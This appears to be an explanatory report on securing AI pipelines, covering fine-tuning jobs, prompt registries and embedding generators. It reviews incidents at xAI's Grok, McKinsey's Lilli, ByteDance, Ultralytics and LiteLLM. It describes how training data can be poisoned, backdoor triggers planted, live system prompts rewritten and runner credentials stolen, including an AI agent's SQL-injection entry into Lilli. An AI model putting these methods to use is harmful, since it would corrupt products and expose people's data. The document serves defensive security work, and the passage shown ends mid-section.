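# Securing CI/CD Pipelines for AI Systems: Fine-Tuning Jobs, Prompt Registries and Embedding Generation

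## What the pipeline contains and how database credentials are audited

Most software companies release their products through a continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) pipeline, a series of automated steps that test, build and deploy software after each change. Products that contain an AI model use the same kind of pipeline with a few additional parts, including three specific to machine learning: fine-tuning jobs, which train a model further; prompt registries, which store the instructions a model receives; and embedding services, which turn documents into numbers a computer can search by meaning.

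Companies have long limited who has the passwords to their production databases, which hold live customer records, and logged what people do with that access. Whether the machine-learning parts of the pipeline need the same controls depends on what someone with access to them can see and do. The easiest way to see this is to follow one product from end to end.

### From a code commit to a live answer

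This section uses an invented but typical example, an online furniture shop with a support assistant that answers customers' questions about deliveries, returns and damaged goods in a chat. The assistant runs on a large language model that the shop hosts in its own cloud account. The model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers set during training.

A developer commits a change that lets the assistant quote delivery dates, which starts the pipeline. A runner, the machine or container that executes the pipeline's steps, logs in with its own service account, an identity for a program, rather than as the developer. This account usually has broad permissions because the runner has to fetch code, store finished packages, start other jobs and replace the version of the assistant that customers use.

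Once a month the runner also starts a fine-tuning job, which continues training an existing model on new data and produces changed weights. The shop uses last month's support tickets, each with the reply a human agent wrote. The job produces an adapter, a small set of extra weights that loads alongside the base model and makes its answers more like the shop's own. The job can start without a new commit. The Open Source Security Foundation's guide *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* treats this as a separate stage called continuous training, in which the pipeline takes in new data, retrains the model, checks the result and deploys it again.

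The shop keeps the assistant's instructions, called system prompts, in a separate prompt registry, which stores versioned prompts that applications fetch at run time. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, defines a system prompt as a predefined input that guides a model's behaviour and often sets its tone and rules. Support managers write new versions in the registry under their own logins. A movable pointer in the registry, called the production label, determines which version the live assistant receives.

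Every night an embedding generator reads the help articles, the internal wiki and the resolved tickets, splits them into passages and computes an embedding for each passage. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so passages about similar things get similar numbers. The generator writes the passages and their embeddings to a vector database, which returns the passages whose embeddings are nearest to that of a query.

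On Tuesday a customer asks whether she can send back a mattress she has already slept on. The application fetches the prompt under the production label, turns her question into an embedding and gets the closest passages from the vector database. It hands the prompt, the passages and the question to the base model with the adapter loaded, and the model writes the reply. Monday's commit, with its tests and its reviewer, governed only the application code. Everything else that shaped the reply arrived by another route, under another identity:

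| Identity | Can read | Can change or start |
|---|---|---|
| Runner's service account | Source code, test results | Software packages, fine-tuning jobs, the live version |
| Fine-tuning job's service account | Ticket archive, base model | Adapters in the model store |
| Support managers' logins | All prompt versions | Prompts and the production label |
| Embedding generator's service account | Help articles, wiki, resolved tickets | Contents of the vector database |
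| Application's service account | Live prompt, vector database, model | Replies to customers |

### What access to each component gives

Anyone who can read the fine-tuning job's inputs can read the tickets, including customers' names, addresses, orders and complaints. Some tickets also contain credentials. HashiCorp's *Integrating secret hygiene into AI and ML workflows* lists help-desk tickets and support transcripts among the places where credentials and private information slip into training data. HashiCorp sells software for managing secrets and benefits from this warning, but customers do paste passwords into chat windows.

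Someone with write access can change what the model learns. Poisoning means altering training or retrieval data to change a system's behaviour, but an attacker can sometimes change that behaviour without touching the data. In one of OpenSSF's hypothetical attacks, an attacker edits the configuration file that sets how much training data comes from each source, changing an even split to 70/30 in favour of the less carefully curated material. Every record still passes its checks. In another, an insider swaps the starting weights for a subtly modified set just before a scheduled retraining. In a third, an insider fine-tunes the model to give wrong output whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. This is a backdoor, meaning behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

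An adapter is also hard to inspect afterwards, because a reviewer can't read the numerical differences between two adapters the way they can read a changed line of code. The shop can still check the adapter's provenance, a verifiable record of which inputs, code and identity produced it, if somebody kept one.

The fine-tuning job's service account can access the ticket archive, the base model and the model store. Anyone who can edit the job's code, or submit another job under the same account, gets the same access. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, part of a guide from the US research institute RAND, recommends role-based access and least privilege (granting only the permissions needed) for training environments, and warns that vulnerabilities from this phase can spread into production.

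The prompt registry holds less, but anyone who reads the shop's prompts learns the refund limits, the rules for passing a case to a human, the names of the internal tools the assistant can call, and anything an author carelessly left in the text, such as a key to one of those tools. For many companies, leaking most of this would be embarrassing at worst. Write access is more dangerous. Someone who rewrites the system prompt can make the assistant promise refunds or send customers to a different web address, and the change takes effect the next time the application fetches its instructions. The change may not pass through a commit, runner or test, since moving the production label is enough to release it.

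The registry's own access to other systems depends on its features. The shop's registry has a page where managers test draft prompts on the model, so it stores an API key, a kind of password for programs, for the model service. Anyone who takes over the registry also gets that key.

The embedding generator fills the vector database with passages from systems that each had their own access rules. If only six people could open the wiki page on supplier disputes, everyone who can query the vector database can still read the copy there, unless the generator carried the rules across. How much someone could recover from the embeddings alone, without the text, would have to be tested. Anyone with write access to the database can add, alter or delete passages. A false returns policy worded closely enough to customers' questions will appear in the answers, even though the model and the prompt are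 still the ones the shop approved.

AWS's *Create a service role for Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases* (2026), a draft page for the company's European Sovereign Cloud, shows what access such a generator's identity needs. The service does the shop's nightly job for AWS customers. Its role must read the storage that holds the source documents and call an embedding model. If the documents are in Confluence, SharePoint or Salesforce, the role must also read the stored secrets used to log in to those systems. For Confluence, it may also have to overwrite the secret, because the access token expires after 60 minutes by default and the service writes fresh tokens back for the next run. AWS's sample policy for its S3 vector store lets the role add, read, delete and query vectors. If the customer keeps embeddings in Aurora, AWS's relational database, the role can execute SQL statements on the cluster,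 which gives the embedding generator database access.

Not every deployment needs all of this, and the people who configure an embedding generator choose how much it can access. AWS tells customers to include only the necessary permissions. The permissions listed in AWS's *Create a service role for managed Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases* cover the embedding model and the data source but not a vector database. AWS's policy for SageMaker Unified Studio, a workbench for data and AI projects, limits the role to resources with the same project tag.

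### How a well-run organisation guards database credentials

The furniture shop takes card payments, so it already falls under the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024). The standard is a good benchmark because it gives specific figures where most guidance is vague. Several of the rules below, including those on service accounts, became mandatory only after 31 March 2025.

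| Practice | What the Council asks for | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | People and service accounts get the fewest permissions their work needs; the default is "deny all" | 7.2.1, 7.2.2, 7.2.5, 7.3.3 |
| Limits on direct queries | Only the responsible administrators query stored card data directly; other users go through an application or similar | 7.2.6 |
| Care of secrets | No hard-coded passwords for service accounts that a person could log in with; periodic changes, and a change on any suspicion of compromise | 8.6.2, 8.6.3 |
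| Separation of duties | Different people configure a system and approve the change; those who administer access do not administer audit | Guidance to 7.2.1 |
| Logging | A record of every individual's access to card data, every administrator's action, every failed attempt and every pause in the log | 10.2.1 |
| Protected logs | Few readers, no editing, prompt copies to a central server, an alert if anyone alters old entries | 10.3 |
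| Log review and alerts | Automated review at least daily; an alert when logging itself fails | 10.4.1, 10.7.2 |
| Retention | Twelve months of logs, the last three ready for immediate analysis | 10.5.1 |
| Access review | Every six months for user accounts; for service accounts, at an interval that a risk analysis sets | 7.2.4, 7.2.5.1 |

The table omits short-lived secrets because the Council does not require them. It suggests changing service account passwords at least once a year. Its closest guidance to short-lived secrets is a note on privileged access management, which means granting administrator rights for a task and revoking them straight afterwards. A company whose database credentials expire after an hour goes well beyond the standard. Separation of duties is also guidance in the standard, not a requirement. The US government's catalogue of security controls, from the National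 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists it as a separate control, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* likewise calls for keeping access administrators away from audit functions.

An audit log is a tamper-resistant record of who did what to which resource, when, and with what result. The PCI Security Standards Council specifies six fields for each entry: the user, event type, date and time, success or failure, origin, and affected data or system. A company whose operating system or application already logs each individual's access to card data may not need separate database logs, according to the Council's *Does PCI DSS require both database and application logging?* (2022).

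The record must include reads. In cloud logging, management events record changes to a resource's configuration, and data events record reads or writes of its contents. A log with only management events would show that somebody created the shop's vector database in March but not who has read it since, so it matters whether a platform logs data events by default.

The Council also wrote its logging rules with people in mind. They cover user activity, including any time a person logs in as a service account. Bytebase's *Database access control for PCI DSS*, a vendor's guide, gives the example of an engineer who borrows the application's credentials to debug production. The rules apply less clearly to an application's routine, unattended reads, which make up nearly all the reads in the shop's pipeline. A company that copied these rules word for word could leave its fine-tuning job and embedding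 generator largely unrecorded. Least privilege does cover unattended processes, since the Council applies it to service accounts and the NIST control in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* extends it to "processes acting on behalf of users".

### The argument for equal treatment

As premises and a conclusion, the case for treating the machine-learning components like database credentials goes as follows:

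1. Organisations control and audit production database credentials strictly because of what a holder can do: read sensitive data, change data that live systems rely on, or move on to other systems.
2. Anything else that gives a person or a program such powers deserves the same controls, whatever its name.
3. Fine-tuning jobs, prompt registries and embedding generators each give at least one of these powers. They hold data as sensitive as a database's, or can change how a live product behaves, or carry broad credentials.
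4. Organisations should therefore control and audit access to them as strictly as access to production database credentials.

The second premise is hard to reject, and the card industry already acts on something like it. The PCI Security Standards Council allows live card numbers in a test environment only if that environment has all the protections that apply in production. A fine-tuning job moves live customer text into a development environment, so by the same reasoning the protections should move with it. ETSI has a similar requirement for AI systems. Developers must keep dedicated environments for model tuning, with least privilege, and training data that isn't public must stay inside the training and development environments.

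The argument relies on the third premise for its facts, and the word "or" in that premise matters because a component may give only one of the three powers. A registry that gives only the power to change live behaviour needs tight control of writes and a log of every change, but it does not obviously need a log of every read if the shop would be willing to publish the prompts. The conclusion holds at full strength only for a component that gives all three powers, as the shop's embedding generator does, and its fine-tuning job does too if the service account has broad permissions. For the registry, the argument supports strict control of changes and of the stored API key, but it gives weaker support for restricting reads.

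A sceptic could also argue that prompts are more like source code than passwords. Code can change live behaviour too, yet companies let dozens of engineers read it and control changes by having a second person review each edit and the pipeline test it. On this view, a prompt belongs in the commit, where Monday's delivery-date change was, and a vault adds little. The two positions overlap, since the Council's note on separation of duties also recommends an independent check on changes.

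Published guidance for AI systems partly supports equal treatment. RAND includes access control and logging in all four phases of an AI system's life, from design to operation, and safeguards on the CI/CD pipeline from development onward. ETSI requires developers to create an audit trail that covers models, datasets and prompts. However, it only recommends logging changes to system prompts (using "should" rather than the binding "shall"), and its provisions don't mention embeddings.

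Prompts and adapters are only loosely comparable to credentials, because they are assets that credentials give access to. The equivalent of a database password is the login to the registry or the service account of the fine-tuning job, and the equivalent of a prompt or an adapter is a row of customer data. The database standard can sensibly be adapted by applying its rules on accounts and secrets to whatever gives access to the components, and its rules on card data to their contents.

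Leaked text is harder to recover from than a leaked password or tampering. When a database password leaks, an administrator can replace it within minutes, which makes the old one useless. The shop can often undo tampering by moving the production label back to an earlier prompt or reloading last month's adapter, as long as it knows when the tampering began. Once someone has copied ten thousand support tickets from the vector database, though, a new password only protects tickets that haven't been copied. The shop can still warn the customers who wrote the stolen tickets, but without a log of reads it will struggle to identify those customers.

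## Incidents in which prompts or training jobs were open to change

Real companies have had the same kinds of problems as the invented furniture shop. At xAI, people twice changed a live chatbot's instructions without approval. An outside security firm found a way to rewrite the instructions of an AI assistant that tens of thousands of McKinsey employees use. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with colleagues' training jobs and then sued him. Much of the detail comes from people with a reputation to protect or a product to sell, so it matters who made each claim.

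### Two edits to Grok's prompt

Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In February 2025, within days of the release of Grok 3, users noticed a new line in its system prompt instructing Grok to ignore sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. xAI let users read the prompt, so they didn't have to infer the wording from odd answers.

xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the edit in posts on X, as Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. He wrote that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", thinking it would help. xAI reverted it once people complained, and Babuschkin concluded that "the system is working as it should".

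That description is generous, because the part that worked was a few strangers reading the prompt. Nothing inside xAI stopped the edit. Babuschkin said the employee who made it had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, yet that employee could change what a live product told the public.

The second edit came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, when somebody altered the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The bot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in threads about unrelated subjects, including enterprise software, and this time users noticed. In a statement the next day, which VentureBeat printed in full, xAI said that the edit was unauthorised, that it had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that it had bypassed the existing code review for prompt changes. By then xAI had reversed the edit, according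 to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and to staff a monitoring team around the clock. Only the added checks can stop a bad edit before customers see its effects. Publication helps outsiders catch one sooner, provided that the published text is the same text the live bot uses. The monitoring team reads answers after Grok has given them.

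The sceptic holds that prompts belong with source code, where a second person reviews each change. By May, xAI had such a review, and somebody bypassed it. The sceptic may still be right about where prompts belong, but a review process offers little protection if people can release a prompt without it. Permissions have to enforce the review. In the furniture shop, that would mean no manager could move the production label alone.

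xAI also went the opposite way on reading. A company that thought of its prompts as passwords would not put them on GitHub. Whatever the case for keeping other companies' prompts secret, the Grok edits support strict control of changes and give no reason to restrict readers.

xAI named nobody for the May edit, and VentureBeat noted that the company gave no technical detail about what had changed or how the change slipped through. When a user asked, Grok itself blamed a "rogue employee", and the reply circulated widely. It is text that a language model generated and has no value as testimony. The stated time of the edit suggests that xAI kept some record of prompt changes, but the company never disclosed whether that record included a name. Its reference to "code review" also suggests that the prompt lived in something like a code repository, so these may not be failures of a prompt registry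 in the strict sense.

### A way into McKinsey's Lilli

Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI assistant, uses the firm's documents to answer questions. McKinsey built it much as the furniture shop built its assistant. McKinsey's technology chief at the time told The Stack, a technology news site, that the firm had processed "all of the firm's knowledge" into vector stores with OpenAI's embedding models.

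On 28 February 2026, an AI agent belonging to CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, found a way into the production database of Lilli, McKinsey's AI platform. Most public information about the incident comes from CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*. The agent had no credentials, but it found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints (the addresses at which a program accepts requests), and 22 of them required no login. One of these wrote employees' search queries to the database.

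That endpoint had an SQL injection flaw, which lets a visitor's text become part of a database command written in SQL. Lilli's developers had protected the values that users typed, but the application inserted the accompanying field names directly into the SQL. The database's error messages repeated those names, which pointed the agent to the flaw. CodeWall wrote that the database began returning live production data after fifteen attempts. The whole job took two hours and, the founder told The Stack, cost $20 in computing.

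CodeWall counted 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. It also counted 95 configurations across 12 model types, including Lilli's system prompts, and 3.68 million document chunks, which are the passages Lilli retrieves to answer questions. An intruder could have read these passages directly, without recovering text from embeddings.

Later retellings describe write access more broadly than CodeWall's post does. CodeWall claimed read and write access to the entire production database and said the prompts were stored there. It listed the passages among finds "beyond the database" and said only that anyone could read them. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), a commentary by a fellow of the business school's AI lab, describes 95 writable system prompts where CodeWall's post has 95 "configs". The post supports the claim that someone could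 have rewritten Lilli's prompts, but it doesn't establish how many, or whether the passages were also writable.

CodeWall did not claim to have altered anything, and said it had limited its testing to verification. It emailed McKinsey on 1 March. The next day McKinsey closed the unauthenticated endpoints, took a development environment offline and blocked the public documentation. CodeWall published its post on 9 March.

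McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), dated 11 March, confirms that the vulnerability existed and was fixed within hours. The company wrote that its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found "no evidence" that the researcher or any other unauthorized person accessed clients' data or confidential material. McKinsey did not mention prompts, its own research or its employees' accounts. The first sign of success that CodeWall reported was an employee's identifier, which is not client data, so the two companies do not directly contradict each other.

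The security analyst Edward Kiledjian examined the claims in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026) and judged the flaw credible but its scope unproven. CodeWall published no screenshots, hashes or proof-of-concept material. Kiledjian objected most that CodeWall's post did not distinguish between what the agent could reach, what it opened and what it copied out. The 46.5 million figure might be the number of messages the agent retrieved or a row count it worked out from the database's structure. He also doubted that the agent could have extracted the data in two hours, because extraction through this kind of flaw is usually slow.

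CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the post and agreed on the publication date. If so, McKinsey saw the post's numbers and left them in, which is weak evidence that they are accurate. McKinsey has not publicly endorsed them.

### Whether a changed prompt leaves a trace

CodeWall claims in its post that "a modified prompt leaves no log trail". A prompt stored in a database is a row in a table, so an attacker could replace it with a single write in a system that makes writes all day. Tools that watch for the altered files or unfamiliar processes that a compromised server tends to leave would miss the change.

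But databases can keep their own logs. If McKinsey's database recorded the commands it executed, the log would include the edit, its time and the account that made it. Kiledjian called the claim "too absolute" for this reason. He argued that whether a company can detect the change depends on its audit logging, configuration versioning and anomaly monitoring.

Such a log entry would still be of limited help to an investigator. In an injection attack, the application sends the command to the database through its own service account, so the entry for the malicious edit would carry the same account name as every legitimate write. To find out where the request came from, somebody would have to match the time against the web server's log, if the company had kept it. The card industry's rule that each entry must identify the user and the origin is harder to apply when the recorded user is an application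 carrying out an attacker's request.

Version history has a similar weakness. If the application saves the old prompt each time a manager edits it, an attacker who writes directly to the table can change the prompt without saving the old one. To detect such a change, either the database itself must keep the history or a separate system must compare the live prompt with an approved copy.

So CodeWall's claim is wrong as a general statement but may be right about particular companies, perhaps including McKinsey. Neither company has disclosed what Lilli's database logged. McKinsey's finding of "no evidence" of access is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the logs would have recorded it.

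### A new target or an old bug

CodeWall presented the prompts as the main lesson of the Lilli incident, writing that "AI prompts are the new Crown Jewel assets" and that almost nobody protects them as high-value targets. An attacker who rewrote Lilli's instructions could skew a financial model or a strategic recommendation, or remove the rules about what Lilli must refuse. Consultants trust Lilli because it is their own firm's tool, so they would pass the results on to clients.

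Michael D'Angelo, a co-founder of Promptfoo, read the same events differently in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*. Promptfoo also sells security products for AI applications. Based on the public record, he described an application-security incident that reached an AI system. He attributed it to missing logins and unsafely built SQL commands, which have caused damage in web applications for decades, and not to anyone tricking the model. The AI-specific part, he wrote, was the "blast radius", not the entry point. He advised companies to look for endpoints that skip authentication, check that employees can open only their own records, and stop storing prompts and retrieval rules as ordinary editable rows.

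Each company's interpretation suits its business. CodeWall was looking for early customers and ended its post by inviting readers to get in touch. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* called the hack a calling card but acknowledged that the potential fallout was new.

D'Angelo gives the better account of how the agent got in, since every step would also have worked against a holiday-booking site. CodeWall is more convincing about the consequences, although it is easy to overstate how new they are. Protecting data from unauthorised change is among the oldest aims in security, and companies have always had database settings that alter what a product does. Traditional security frameworks therefore do have a category for the prompt exposure, although Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, told The Stack that they lack one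 for this class of risk. The newer part is that a few sentences of plain English can redirect every answer an assistant gives, and the altered answers may look normal.

The two readings lead to much the same work. D'Angelo wants prompts to be "governed configuration", and CodeWall says they rarely have access controls, version history or integrity monitoring. But a company that accepted D'Angelo's reading would fix the endpoints first, while one that accepted CodeWall's would start by protecting the prompts.

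Lilli is an unusual case for the question of equal treatment because its prompts were already in a production database, so McKinsey could have applied database controls to them without relying on an analogy. If CodeWall described the flaw correctly, the endpoint only needed to save search queries, but its database access extended to the prompts. A separate account limited to the search table would have kept the prompts out of reach, although the injection flaw would have remained. The card standard already requires this kind of least-privilege access for service accounts.

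### The tampered training jobs at ByteDance

The ByteDance case concerns training and is the only one of these cases that led to a court ruling. In 2024 a team in the company's commercial technology division was training research models that generate images and video. Its members, several of them interns, shared a large GPU cluster. In August ByteDance dismissed one of the interns, Tian Keyu.

The interference became public in October, when posts on Chinese social media described an attack on 8,000 GPUs and losses of $10 million. ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern but called those figures "seriously exaggerated". It said the interference had not affected its online business, commercial projects or large models, as Rogelberg (2024) reported in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*.

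In an internal notice of 5 November 2024, ByteDance told its staff that in June and July the intern, unhappy with how the team allocated resources, had written and altered code to attack the training tasks of research projects. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reproduced the notice in *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026). The company then sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, in a Beijing district court, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2024). It also sought 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, TechNode reported.

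The court ordered Tian to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the company's claim for 8 million yuan in damages and its demand for an apology, as 凤凰网 reported in *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Bloomberg, which reviewed a ruling in the case, reported that he also forfeited his wages, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板"AI教母"？* (2026). Tian has called the award fair. ByteDance's appeal was still undecided in mid-October 2026.

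By then the dispute over the facts had reopened. On 12 October Tian gave his version on a podcast, and within a day former colleagues published a long rebuttal that five of them signed by name. 虎嗅网, a Chinese business site, set the two side by side in *田柯宇发誓，说谎会"终生研究受挫"* (2026). With ByteDance's notice, that makes three accounts:

| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | June and July 2024 | About ten days | March to July 2024 |
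| Target | Training tasks of research projects | One other intern's tasks, about five times | Two projects, through files the team shared |
| Method | Writing and altering code | A program, written with GPT's help, that stopped or froze tasks | Altered model weights and training software, disguised as random faults |
| Effect | Wasted resources; no harm to commercial products | Disruption to the targeted intern's experiments and wasted time for everyone, but no effect on other members' research | Months of failed runs and debugging in three cities |

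Tian said he acted because the other intern had been shutting down people's programs and the team's leader did nothing about it. He rejects the word "poisoning" and says he stopped the other intern's tasks by hand, as 杨 (2026) reported in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应"模型投毒"*. He also told the podcast that he had never touched anyone else's experiments, according to 虎嗅网. The longer timeline appeared before the rebuttal, in *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, which accused him of sabotaging at least two projects over five months. 虎嗅网 cautioned in *双面田柯宇* (2026) that the colleagues' statement is one side's account, and Tian had not publicly answered its technical claims by 15 October.

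Tian's colleagues said their training runs had been failing unpredictably for months, and they could not tell whether the hardware, the data or the code was at fault. By their account, on 30 July somebody investigating a failed run noticed strange changes in the data-loading code on one machine. The breakthrough came from that machine's login records, which listed only its owner and Tian, 凤凰网 reported, and the next day the team found suspicious scripts in his personal directory. ByteDance's investigators needed the scripts as well, because a login record can show who was on a machine but not who edited a particular file.

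If the colleagues are right, better records would have ended the trouble much sooner. They allege that Tian used administrator rights to replace parts of the shared training software and then restored the files' original modification dates. Those dates would have looked normal, but a log on a server he could not edit would have kept the true time. They also allege that in March he submitted code that mixed random noise into the weights of a language model another project depended on. He submitted it to ByteDance's own repository, so the company had a record of the change from the start, but nobody read it.

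In the same incident, the affected project recovered when its author downloaded a fresh copy of the weights from Hugging Face, a public model library, 虎嗅网 reported. An even easier check, and the simplest form of provenance checking, would have been to compare the shared copy's checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, with that of the public copy. This would have revealed any alteration within minutes.

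Whichever account is correct, there was a problem with permissions. Tian admits that he stopped training jobs that were not his. He also said that the other intern had administrator rights and stopped jobs too. Least privilege would have let each intern control only their own jobs.

The case is less informative about products, because these were research models and ByteDance says no customer used an affected one. The alleged tampering made training fail, which wasted people's time and computing power. Making a model train successfully and then misbehave would require different methods, and nobody has accused Tian of attempting that.

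### How common such events are

These cases show that such incidents can happen, but not how often, because each became public for reasons unrelated to frequency. Millions of people see Grok's answers, CodeWall wanted publicity, and ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024 but confirmed it publicly only after rumours spread in October. A company that discovers an unapproved prompt edit in an internal tool has little reason to announce it, and it may never notice an edit that makes answers only slightly worse.

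Commentators have made confident claims on little evidence. CodeWall wrote that prompts "rarely" have access controls or version history, but gave no count. Wharton's commentary discussed Lilli alongside a leak at Sears Home Services, where a researcher found 3.7 million chatbot transcripts in databases without passwords, and concluded that the two "aren't anomalies". That may be true, but two incidents picked from the news can't establish it. The Sears leak exposed conversations, and the commentary doesn't suggest that anyone could have changed how the company's chatbot behaved.

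Incident databases collect many cases in one place, but they inherit the weaknesses of their sources. The AI Incident Database classed Lilli as an incident because a report "alleges" that unauthorised access took place. The OECD's monitor gathers cases from the news automatically. In its entry, *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary changed McKinsey's "no evidence" of access to client data into the categorical claim that "no client data was compromised". Anyone adding up the cases in both databases would count Lilli twice, although both entries are based largely on CodeWall's blog post.

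Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many companies keep prompts in editable tables or let interns change shared training software, and nobody knows that. These cases also have no comparison group. An unauthorised edit got past xAI's review process, but any edits that the process stopped were not reported in the news.

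## Incidents in which the build system itself was compromised

The xAI employee who edited Grok's prompt and the ByteDance intern who stopped his colleague's training jobs both used access they already had. An outsider can get similar access by taking over a runner and copying its credentials. Since December 2024, attackers have broken into the release processes of two widely used AI packages, Ultralytics once and LiteLLM twice. The maintainers published far more detail than xAI or McKinsey did. They explained clearly how the attackers got the credentials, but wrote much less about what the attackers did with them.

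### Why runners attract attackers

Before the furniture shop's runner can test Monday's commit, it downloads the packages the assistant depends on, often hundreds. It also fetches tools that check the code, scan it for known weaknesses and build the finished package. The shop's developers wrote almost none of this software, yet all of it executes on the runner. Unless the shop isolates the steps, any of these programs can read credentials meant for the others.

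The runner's service account has broad permissions. If the tests ask the assistant real questions, the runner also needs keys for the prompt registry, the embedding model and the vector database. Some teams also let it read training storage and write to the model store. An attacker who copies everything on the runner may therefore get into every system the pipeline touches, whereas a stolen database password would give access to only one database.

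Theft from a runner is also hard to spot because programs routinely read environment variables for legitimate reasons. Pipelines usually pass secrets to programs in these variables, which are named values that any program in the same environment can read.

An attacker used 4,837 stolen GitHub accounts to plant a program that steals pipeline secrets, and it ran in at least 1,806 repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026).

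### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics uses the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public package repository, to distribute its popular Python package for detecting objects in images. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traces an attack on the package to the project's GitHub Actions workflows, the scripts that GitHub runs to build and publish it. The attacker then obtained the project's PyPI token, a credential for uploading new versions.

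An attacker compromised the Ultralytics PyPI package through cache poisoning (Gooding, 2024, *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*). GitHub Actions runners keep some files between runs to save time, and the attacker got altered files into that cache. Ultralytics' own pipeline then built the altered files into version 8.3.41.

That version stayed online for about 12 hours, and 8.3.42, also malicious, stayed up for one hour. Two days later the attacker bypassed GitHub Actions and uploaded two more versions directly to PyPI, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). Gooding attributes the second compromise to API tokens that the project had not replaced after the first.

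The malicious versions installed a cryptominer, a program that uses the victim's processor to earn cryptocurrency. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) says the number of victims may be substantial but gives no count. The known harm is modest given that the attacker could run code on the machines of people who build vision models.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

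LiteLLM is an open-source library and gateway that lets an application call more than 100 language models in a single format, so machines that run it tend to hold keys for AI services. LiteLLM's founders explained the March compromise in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026).

The LiteLLM compromise began with Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's pipeline ran. On 19 March attackers rewrote tags in a Trivy repository to point to a malicious release, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. A Git tag is a movable label for a version of code, much like the production label in a prompt registry. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to one known version, so its pipeline fetched the altered scanner.

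Every step of the pipeline ran in one environment containing permanent credentials for publishing to PyPI and two container image registries. The pipeline's scanner could therefore read these credentials, although it didn't need them. On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. LiteLLM later confirmed that no malicious code had reached the main branch of its repository, so reviewing the code there would not have revealed the attack.

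The malicious versions searched each machine that installed them for environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys administrators use to log in to servers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) told users to treat any credentials on such a machine as compromised. LiteLLM repeated this advice in its *Security Update* on the Mistral AI package, which attackers compromised in May 2026.

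The malware took database passwords along with everything else. A company may keep its database password in a vault and its vector database key in a settings file, but once a runner has loaded both, the same program can steal both. It therefore makes little sense to have stricter rules for one than for the other, at least for credentials on a runner.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. Downloads can outnumber victims, since one company's runners may install the same package many times a day. The report also estimated that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations were set to fetch the newest version. LiteLLM's official container image was safe because it used pinned versions.

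Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, is the best-known victim. It confirmed a breach and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026). The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes, including source code and database records. Mercor did not answer questions about that claim. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and a class action affecting more than 40,000 people followed (The Next Web, *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk*, 2026).

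The Next Web also wrote that the attack had exposed the methods used to train leading models. Two days earlier, Nolan had treated the loss of customers' datasets and project details as unconfirmed. Of these cases, Mercor's comes closest to a theft of training data, but it was unclear how Lapsus$ had got from LiteLLM to Mercor's files.

In August the security company CloudSEK (2026) said the theft had potentially affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 pipelines. These figures are a reconstruction of exposure and need independent verification. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) included this caveat, but TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* omitted it and described the companies and pipelines as compromised.

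TechRadar also reported that the researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the stolen keys nearly five months after the attack and found they still worked, although the organisation concerned insisted it had replaced them.

### LiteLLM again, October 2026

After March, LiteLLM replaced its publishing credentials and built a new pipeline with isolated environments. The next attacker came in through a different tool.

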